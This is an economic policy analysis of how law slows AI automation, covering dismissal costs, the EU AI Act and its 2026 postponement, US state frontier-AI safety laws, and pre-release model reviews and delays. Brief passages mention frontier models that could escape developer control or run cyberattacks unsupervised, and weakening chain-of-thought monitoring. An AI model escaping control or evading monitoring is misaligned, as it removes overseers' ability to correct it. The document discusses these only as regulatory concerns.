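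It is hard to tell how much the East Coast dockworkers' ban on full automation has slowed its adoption, because the technology is still weak. West Coast dockworkers have a different union, which accepted automation in its 2008 contract, yet by 2024 only three terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated their yards on a large scale. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The future of automated ports* (2018) that automation cut terminals' operating costs by 15% to 35% but also lowered their productivity by 7% to 15%. Given these results, many East Coast employers might have kept human operators even without a ban. Better software would increase the savings they lose because of it.

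### Automating posts that nobody holds

These protections apply only to people who already have jobs. A company can leave a post empty when someone retires, or design a new office around AI from the start, without dismissing anybody. Dismissal costs may even encourage this, because an employer that expects to pay to dismiss a worker later will count that payment as a cost of hiring.

Some evidence supports this. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) found that US manufacturing plants used more capital per worker and became less productive after state courts made it easier for employees to sue over dismissal. But employment also grew strongly, which the theory does not predict, and the economists called their findings tentative.

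In 1990, Italy raised dismissal costs only for firms with fewer than 15 employees, so researchers could compare these firms with larger ones. Cingano, Leonardi, Messina and colleagues (2016), in *Employment Protection Legislation, Capital Investment and Access to Credit*, found that capital per worker rose in small firms relative to larger ones after the reform. The increase was greater in firms with more cash, which could pay for equipment without borrowing.

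Other research suggests that strict dismissal rules can also discourage firms from adopting new technology. Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2016), in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, found that risky, innovative industries were smaller in countries with such rules. If an unproven technology fails, the firm may have to dismiss staff, so high dismissal costs make firms less willing to try it. The same rules may lead a firm to buy a proven machine to avoid hiring, yet hesitate over one that would force it to reorganise. AI has probably become more like the proven machine as its reliability has improved, but these studies measured ordinary investment and older technology, not software that can take over a whole office job.

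### Displacement cost in an economic model

A modeller can represent dismissal rules as a one-off cost, D, for each worker whom a firm removes. Let w be the worker's annual pay and c the annual cost of having AI do the same job. Without D, the firm switches as soon as c falls below w. With it, the firm has a reason to wait. Each year of waiting saves interest on D at a rate i, and there is a chance q that the worker leaves anyway, in which case the firm never pays D at all. It therefore dismisses the worker only when

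w − c > (i + q) × D

The delay depends on how fast AI gets cheaper, assuming a 5% interest rate and a 10% chance each year that a worker leaves. The last column uses Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate from benchmarks.

| Cost per displaced worker | AI cost at which the firm dismisses | Delay if AI costs halve yearly | Delay if they fall 13-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months' pay | 97.5% of pay | 2 weeks | 4 days |
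| 6 months' pay | 92.5% of pay | 6 weeks | 11 days |
| 30 months' pay | 62.5% of pay | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 60 months' pay | 25% of pay | 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 80 months' pay or more | None | Until the worker leaves | Until the worker leaves |

The halving column is probably closer to what a firm experiences, because the cost of integrating and supervising AI falls more slowly than the cost of running it. Even in that column, double severance for a 15-year employee in China delays replacement by only eight months, and California's notice period delays it by two weeks at most. Only a dismissal cost of several years' pay, or an outright ban on dismissal, delays replacement for long.

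A ban would have a large effect in a fast transition. If a tenth of workers left each year, employers could automate only 27% of existing posts within three years, and reaching half would take more than six years. In the earlier illustration, AI goes from being able to do 10% of tasks to all of them in under four years.

For vacant posts, D either has no effect or speeds up automation. If a firm expects to dismiss a new employee after two years at a cost of three months' pay, hiring that person costs an extra 12.5% of their pay each year. The firm would choose AI while it was still slightly more expensive than the worker's pay, about two months earlier if AI costs halve each year. A new company has no existing staff to protect and can automate from its first day. If it undercuts an older competitor, that competitor may close and its employees lose their jobs anyway.

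The model therefore needs to track occupied posts separately from new and vacant ones, and apply D only when a firm removes a worker. It should also count the output lost elsewhere in the economy when dismissal rules keep people in jobs that AI could do, since those people would add more to output by doing tasks that AI cannot do yet. Licences cause a similar loss by keeping displaced workers out of reserved professions.

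## The EU AI Act: conditions on high-risk uses and their postponement

The European Union's AI Act governs the AI systems that firms use to automate work. It came into force on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. Its most demanding part, a set of conditions on "high-risk" uses, was due to start on August 2, 2026, but six days before that date an amendment postponed it. These conditions have not yet applied to anyone, although critics often blame the Act for slow automation in Europe.

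### Duties that depend on the use

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits a few uses, such as inferring the emotions of workers and students in most circumstances, and allows high-risk uses under conditions. Some other systems require only disclosure, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties for the rest, including most translation and accounting software. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

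A company can therefore use a model to draft advertisements without meeting any high-risk conditions, but has to meet them if it uses the same model to rank job applicants. The high-risk uses that matter most for labour come from Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, which reproduces the Act's list, and from EU product safety law:

| Area | High-risk uses | Whose work they affect |
|---|---|---|
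| Hiring and management | Filtering applications, deciding promotions and dismissals, monitoring performance | Recruiters and managers |
| Credit and insurance | Scoring borrowers, pricing life and health insurance | Loan officers and underwriters |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking, watching for cheating | Teachers and admissions staff |
| Public services | Deciding who gets benefits, ranking emergency calls | Caseworkers and dispatchers |
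| Safety components | Keeping power, water, traffic or regulated products safe | Operators and technicians |

The list also covers biometrics, policing, migration and the courts. Most of these uses involve decisions about individuals. Programming, bookkeeping and customer service are not on the list, so the high-risk rules don't cover much of the work that AI does best. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. A modeller cannot treat that range as a share of work, because one application might do the work of ten people and another the work of ten thousand.

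A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A program that checks whether a benefit claim is complete would probably be exempt, while one that decides the claim would not. This gives a benefits office a reason to automate the preparation and leave the decision to a caseworker.

General chatbots are a likely way for high-risk uses to escape the Act's conditions. An employer that uses one to rank applicants changes its purpose and takes on the developer's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the developer does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A small employer could hardly meet those duties alone, and regulators would have trouble detecting that a manager had pasted CVs into a chatbot.

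### Before and during use

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, check the training and test data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee it. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

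The system must then pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed uses. For products such as many medical devices, an outside body that already inspects the product also checks the AI. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

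The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must assess how using a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

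| Duty | Who pays | When | Keeps a human in the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, data checks, documentation | Provider | Mostly once per system, then updates | No |
| Quality management system | Provider | Once per company, then yearly upkeep | No |
| Conformity assessment | Provider | Once per system and after major changes | No |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Provider | Continuously | No |
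| Rights assessment and notices | Deployer | Mostly before first use | No |
| Human oversight | Deployer | Continuously | Yes |

Breaking the high-risk duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $500 per violation under California's law on automated dismissals.

The Act's human oversight requirement is looser than the sign-off that US law requires for mammograms. The person overseeing a system has to understand its limits and be able to override its results or stop it, but doesn't have to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank might argue that one employee can oversee thousands of credit decisions a day. If regulators accept that, oversight will barely limit automation, but if they expect the employee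 to look at each case, the time needed to check cases will limit it, as it does in radiology.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts some of the same decisions. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for consent, certain contracts and cases where other laws allow it. Postponing the AI Act did not suspend that right, so a lender that wants to fully automate its lending decisions still has to meet one of the exceptions.

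### What compliance costs

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €10,000 at most for a company that already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some systems. Commission staff repeated these figures in a 2025 document but conceded that no reliable calculations existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

The €10,000 figure excludes the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff argued that most AI companies already had one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller included it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, an estimate for the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank. Mueller put the cost at €31 billion in total and up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized firm, and expected AI investment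 to fall by almost 20%.

Mueller had drawn on a study that the Brussels research institute CEPS helped write for the Commission, and CEPS objected to how Mueller's think tank used it. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the €31 billion appears to come from adding 17% to all spending on AI. CEPS had meant the 17% only for high-risk systems, which it assumed would be a tenth of all systems, and only for companies that met none of the requirements already. Applying the 17% to high-risk systems alone lowers the cost to 1.7% of AI spending, or about €3 billion over five years. Companies that already test their systems for accuracy would pay less.

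The industry association DIGITALEUROPE has since estimated the cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is more than five times the corrected figure. Companies spend far more on AI than they did in 2021, which may explain some of the difference, but the association also represents companies that would pay these costs.

CEPS has the better argument about the total cost, but Mueller's concern about small firms is justified. CEPS estimates that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Start-ups are the least likely to have one already, although the Act lets them meet some of the requirements in a simplified way.

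Suppose a start-up sells a tool that screens job applications. It pays €330,000 for a quality management system and €17,500 for compliance and verification, and spreads both over five years. With maintenance, that comes to €140,900 a year:

| Applications screened a year | Compliance cost per application |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | €14.09 |
| 100,000 | €1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | €0.14 |

At the EU's average labour cost of €33.50 an hour, a recruiter who spends five minutes on each application costs €2.79 per application. The paperwork would make the tool more expensive than the recruiter at 10,000 applications, but would hardly matter at a million. If the employer has someone spend one minute overseeing each application, that adds €0.56 to each, four times the cost of the paperwork at a million applications. An economic model should therefore treat the provider's duties as a fixed cost, which favours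 large providers, and human oversight as a cost per application, like the radiologist's sign-off.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the Act on November 19, 2025, and the result, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since July 27, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, which sets new dates for the high-risk duties:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
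|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because it was not ready to apply them. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards that would show companies how to comply, but they missed their deadline of August 31, 2025. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), lists both problems. Without those authorities, countries cannot approve the outside bodies that some providers need for a conformity assessment. Under the original dates, those providers could have been left waiting for an assessor, which would have added a review lag of unknown length to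 the cost of complying.

The Omnibus also permanently narrowed the high-risk category. AI that a manufacturer uses solely for efficiency, convenience or automation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that schedules work on a production line, for example, would usually fall outside the Act's high-risk duties. The Omnibus also moved machinery to its own safety law, which must include comparable AI requirements by August 2028.

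Opposition began before the proposal was published. In Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the plans an attempt to "covertly dismantle" Europe's digital protections. The lawyer Francine Cunningham told Euronews (2025) that the process bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. In *AI Omnibus*, the digital rights network EDRi said it wanted lawmakers to reject the whole amendment. EDRi also joined 60 signatories in opposing a plan to let providers stop registering systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk duties. The final law keeps the registration requirement but asks for less information.

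CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), from machine-tool makers and other manufacturers, called for the Omnibus to remove more of the burden on industry. Banks welcomed the delay, but since August they have still had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

### What an announced rule does before it applies

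A company developing a product to sell in two years has to plan for the rules it expects to be in force then. The obstacle AI developers named most often in the Commission's consultation was the lack of standards and guidance (62 replies), followed by uncertainty about which rules would apply to them (52).

The European Commission also surveyed companies that had volunteered to prepare for the Act early. A fifth expected the high-risk duties to cost at least 80% more without standards or similar tools, and another 27% expected them to cost 20% to 50% more. The published percentages suggest that only a few dozen companies answered, and volunteers may not be typical. The answers also don't show whether any company abandoned a product.

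The same announcement can also lead providers to launch earlier. If a provider sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Vara's mammogram software could therefore stay on sale beyond August 2028. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

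This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the product unchanged. Few will want to leave it unchanged for long, because a hiring tool built on a 2027 model would soon fall behind its competitors. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change and make the duties apply, so the exemption delays upgrades more than it keeps old systems in use.

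The postponement also affects how seriously companies take the new dates. Those that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little from it, and others may now wait in case the EU moves the deadline again. A modeller could multiply the expected compliance cost by the probability that the rule starts on time, but would have little basis for estimating that probability.

### AI use in Europe and the United States

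Europeans use AI less at work than Americans. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the US and six European countries in early 2026 and found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of the Europeans. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, the reported time savings were 2.3% of working hours in the US and 1.4% in Europe. Even if EU law had caused the whole difference, it would have held back this kind of automation by less than 1% of working hours.

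The gap between US and EU firms is harder to measure. About 7% of US firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services in early 2025. The EU figure for any business purpose was 20%. Bick and colleagues project 34% for the US, but only 17% of US firms reported such use when the Census Bureau asked them directly in November 2025. The European survey covers eight specific technologies and excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, so its results are not comparable with the US ones. The worker surveys are better evidence because they used the same question everywhere.

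Bick and colleagues found that differences in occupation, industry, firm size and workers' backgrounds accounted for 55% of the gap. Adding whether employers encouraged their staff to use AI accounted for almost all of the rest. Countries whose manufacturers scored well for management in 2013 and 2014, a decade before the AI Act, tended to have more firms using AI in 2025.

The law may still be partly responsible, because legal uncertainty may be one reason European employers encourage AI use less, though the study did not test this. But other comparisons also suggest that the Act is not the main cause. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in 2025, compared with less than 10% in Poland, Greece and Romania, and the same Act applies in all six. Workers in Britain, which is outside the EU, used AI more than those in the five EU countries surveyed but less than Americans.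 The share of EU firms using AI rose from 14% to 20% between early 2024 and early 2025, the period in which the Act came into force.

Within Europe, too, large companies use AI more than small ones. The shares in the EU are about 55% and 17%, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* reports that 70% of the firms in a European Central Bank survey used AI at all. A shortage of skilled staff is another obstacle, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). The central bank's researchers found no sign that adoption had led to job losses, which illustrates that a firm can use AI without automating much.

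Capital and energy probably matter more for building AI in Europe than for using it. A report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, estimated that the EU needs €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year, and found that its companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Expensive power discourages data centres, but it does little to stop an office in Milan from using a chatbot that runs elsewhere. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs about the same in Europe as in the US before tax. Scarce capital may still slow a firm that has to reorganise its work around AI.

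### Late product launches

EU law has had a clearer effect on when some AI products arrive, but the companies and regulators pointed to laws other than the AI Act. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch, because Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about privacy. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. European iPhones got the features about five months after American ones. The same month as Apple's announcement, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025, nearly a year after the assistant's wide release in the US.

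In the earlier illustration, a delay of four or five months on every AI product would keep Europe's permitted share 8 to 10 percentage points behind. The real effect was much smaller because the delayed products were mainly consumer ones, and Europeans could use competing products in the meantime, apart from about four weeks in 2023 when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. For the years before December 2027, a model of European automation should therefore include launch delays for particular products and some cost of preparing for the AI Act, but none of the Act's high-risk duties.

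## Safety review of frontier models before and after release

Under the EU AI Act, a company's heaviest duties depend on what people use its system for. Safety review of a frontier model starts earlier, before anyone knows which jobs the model will do. If a developer holds back a general-purpose model, it delays the automation of every task that only the new model can do, whereas a longer FDA review of a program that reads chest X-rays delays only that task.

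American state laws on frontier models deal with disasters rather than jobs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, escape its developer's control, or help someone build a biological weapon. How much such a law slows automation depends mainly on whether a developer has to wait for permission.

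### What the state laws require

The lightest kind of review requires a developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A stricter kind also requires the developer to report serious incidents to the government. An independent audit, in which outsiders check whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, is stricter still. Under the strictest kind, the developer cannot train or release a model until a reviewer approves.

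| Law | In force | Framework | Incident reports | Independent audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Within 15 days | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | No |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that, of the three laws, only Illinois's requires audits. All three put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois counts a model as frontier if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations.

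*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later.

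The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's legislature cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing power and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

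The Illinois audit has more substance. Under the engrossed bill, which predates the version the governor signed, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers the company's compliance over a year, not the safety of a particular model, and a critical report does not block a release.

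From 2027, the same text bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but developers do not need approval for their models.

### Where governments require approval

No American law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. The federal government came close in May 2026, when a draft executive order proposed a mandatory 90-day review. President Trump rejected it on May 21 over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reports.

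The order Trump signed on June 2 made review voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials showed companies the detailed framework on August 4, but the White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune.

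In July, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set one national standard with risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get approval before release.

China comes closest to requiring safety review before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could sway public opinion. In practice, this works as approval before launch. The assessment mostly covers banned content, however, and the rules exempt companies that do not offer the service to the public, so a Chinese developer can use an unregistered model in its own research.

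### What companies do themselves

The leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

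Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). OpenAI still released it in September 2026, but restricted its advanced cyber features (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). Anthropic similarly released Fable 5, a limited version of its more capable Mythos 5, and gives few customers access to Mythos 5 itself. Such restrictions keep most users from a narrow set of tasks and leave the rest of the model's abilities available.

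Testing costs developers little compared with training. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1 million, excluding the cost of the experts who also tested the model.

Companies also let outsiders review their safety assessments. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before it could do all the research itself.

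In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under both arrangements, the company still decides when to release a model.

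Some critics want the government to set the standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels, like those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level and independent examiners inside the companies. This would be closer to approval than the three state laws are, because companies could no longer decide how dangerous their own models were.

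Government testers already see some models before release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them, and OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to submit its models, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar role. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute but had dropped that request by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

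### Delays so far

The longest interruption with clear dates came from export law. On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic told the Associated Press that the order did not specify the national security concern (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic complied by blocking access for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

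Two weeks after that order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, and the government approved access for each customer, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request. It released the model to the public on July 9, after what its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as "many changes" during talks with officials (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). Quartz (2026) points out that a government-curated list of customers went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order.

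| Model | Limit | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Offline for everyone after a federal order | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Offline after the same order, then open to selected users | From June 12, still restricted in July | Over three weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners at the government's request | June 26 to July 9 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own pause over safety protocols | August to early September | About a month at most |
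| Next OpenAI release, probably GPT-6.1 | Withdrawn by OpenAI over security worries | Late September | Not announced |

The two OpenAI delays at the bottom come from *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) and *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). OpenAI chose both delays itself and might have done so without outside pressure.

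The 13 days for GPT-5.6 are only a rough measure of the effect of the government's request. OpenAI said that uncertainty about the model's abilities was a reason for a phased release, so it might have started with a small group anyway. But officials had seen the model before June 26, and their questions may already have delayed the preview. Most customers could keep using older models, and the newest flagships of both companies were unavailable to the public at the same time for only about five days.

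### What a fixed delay does

In the earlier illustration, where the automatable share grows by 24 percentage points a year, a six-month wait for every new model would keep the permitted share 12 points lower at every date. The automated share would also stay 12 points lower if firms automated each task as soon as the law allowed. Both shares would still grow by 24 points a year, and full automation would arrive six months later.

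The delays in 2026 were much shorter. If every model waited 13 to 19 days, the permitted share would be about one percentage point behind where it would be without the wait. The 30 days in Trump's order would put it two points behind, and the 90 days in the rejected draft would put it six points behind. Delaying a single model has an even smaller effect, because the permitted share catches up as soon as that model is released.

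This calculation assumes that firms adopt AI as fast as the law allows. Many are still working out how to use abilities that models had a year or two ago, so they lose little if the newest model arrives a month late. A delay mainly hurts the heaviest users, such as software companies, which switch to a new model within days.

### When review slows growth itself

A delay before release slows growth unless the developer can keep using the model in its own research. Developers now use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results as they build the next models. If a company cannot use its newest model for this work until a review ends, the next model arrives later, and so does every model after that.

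The size of this effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. If the automatable share is also growing twice as fast, a six-month wait holds back 24 percentage points instead of 12.

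If the 24 points a year already include AI's help, limiting internal use would slow growth. For example, a company might build a new model every six months, with each one adding 12 points, but work at half the speed without AI's help. If a six-month review also barred the company from using each new model internally, it would finish half the work on the next model during the review and the other half in three months at full speed afterward. A new model would then arrive every nine months, and growth would fall to 16 points a year.

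| Years from the start | No review | Six-month review before release | Six-month review before release and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 22% | 18% |
| 2 | 58% | 46% | 34% |
| 3 | 82% | 70% | 50% |
| Time until AI may do every task | 3.75 years | 4.25 years | 6.1 years |

The figures are shares of all tasks, starting from an automatable share of 10%. The last column probably overstates the slowdown, since a company could keep using its previous, approved model during the review. Faster coding also does not speed up research to the same degree. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued this about Anthropic, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, instant coding could at most double their output.

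Internal use also carries some of the risk, because a model that can escape its developer's control could do so before release. The Illinois bill requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that California, too, will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. But none of the three state laws makes a company wait before using its own model, and Trump's order counts its 30 days back from release to outside partners. The Fable order did restrict internal use, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, with no exception for research.

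A shortage of reviewers can also slow growth. Suppose developers submit six models a year and the reviewers can finish four. The backlog then grows by two models a year and the wait by six months a year. The permitted share grows by 16 points a year instead of 24. Developers could avoid this by withdrawing a model from the queue once they had a better one. Each approval would then cover a bigger improvement, and the wait would stop growing.

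The GPT-5.6 review suggests that a queue for safety review could form quickly. It involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Officials can review one or two models a season this way, but probably not every update from every developer. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are already exposing the limits of current testing.

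Finally, a failed review might stop training, as a cap on training compute does. The automatable share then stops growing, at least at that company, and does not catch up when training resumes. If every developer had to stop for six months and then continued at the old pace, the automatable share would stay 12 percentage points lower than without the pause. None of the state laws provides for stopping training after a failed review, but a company can promise to do so in its own framework.

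An economic model needs separate settings for the delay before release and the delay before internal use, as well as a limit on how many AI models reviewers can handle in a year. Assuming no delay before internal use and no limit on reviewer capacity would describe American law in late 2026 fairly well, apart from orders like the one against Anthropic.

### Whether the delay is worth it

Supporters of review argue that some harms cannot be undone. Withdrawing a model can stop it from giving more bad legal advice, but it does not help once someone has used the model to make a biological weapon. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot withdraw the model at all. Supporters therefore consider a month of testing before release worthwhile if it prevents even one such harm.

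How much a safety review costs depends on how fast firms adopt AI. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output. A one-month wait for every model keeps the share of tasks AI is permitted to do two percentage points lower, which would cost around $1 trillion a year on that estimate. The real cost today must be far lower, because firms are far from using AI everywhere it would be profitable. The cost will rise as adoption catches up, so a review that costs almost nothing in 2026 could later become expensive even if it takes the same amount of time.

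Review might also speed up automation in the long run by preventing a disaster that would make governments far stricter. Suppose such a disaster led them to halt all frontier training for two years, lowering the automatable share by 48 points. A one-month review of every model lowers it by two points, so review would be worthwhile for speed alone if it reduced the chance of that halt by more than about four percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but California's decision to ban Waymo from its freeways shows how quickly regulators can withdraw permission after a few alarming incidents.

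Less evidence supports the related claim that review makes customers trust AI and so adopt it sooner. For instance, about half of American radiologists do not use AI, even though the FDA has cleared AI tools for radiology.

A review can earn trust only if it is good at finding dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the government should rely on verifiable evidence about AI systems, not on faith in institutions. That is hard to reconcile with a federal framework that the White House will not publish. Finding dangers may also be getting harder. According to InfoQ, OpenAI's report on Astra described a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Reviewers who learn less from that reasoning will need other tests, which could take longer.

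OpenAI objects that limits like those on GPT-5.6 keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems against attack. This is a strong objection to a long review, since attackers may get similar abilities from another model in the meantime. It is weaker against a short review that gives defenders access first, which the government could arrange by choosing them as the first partners. Both leading companies accept some form of review. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

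Critics also worry that review protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and test teams. The state laws mostly avoid this by putting the audits and the heaviest reporting on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Requiring approval for every model would favour large companies, because they can keep selling older models while they wait, but a start-up with one product would earn nothing. Restricted releases can also favour some customers. The 20 or so partners with early access to GPT-5.6 had a better tool than their competitors for 13 days. That hardly matters, but a six-month lead could decide who wins a market.

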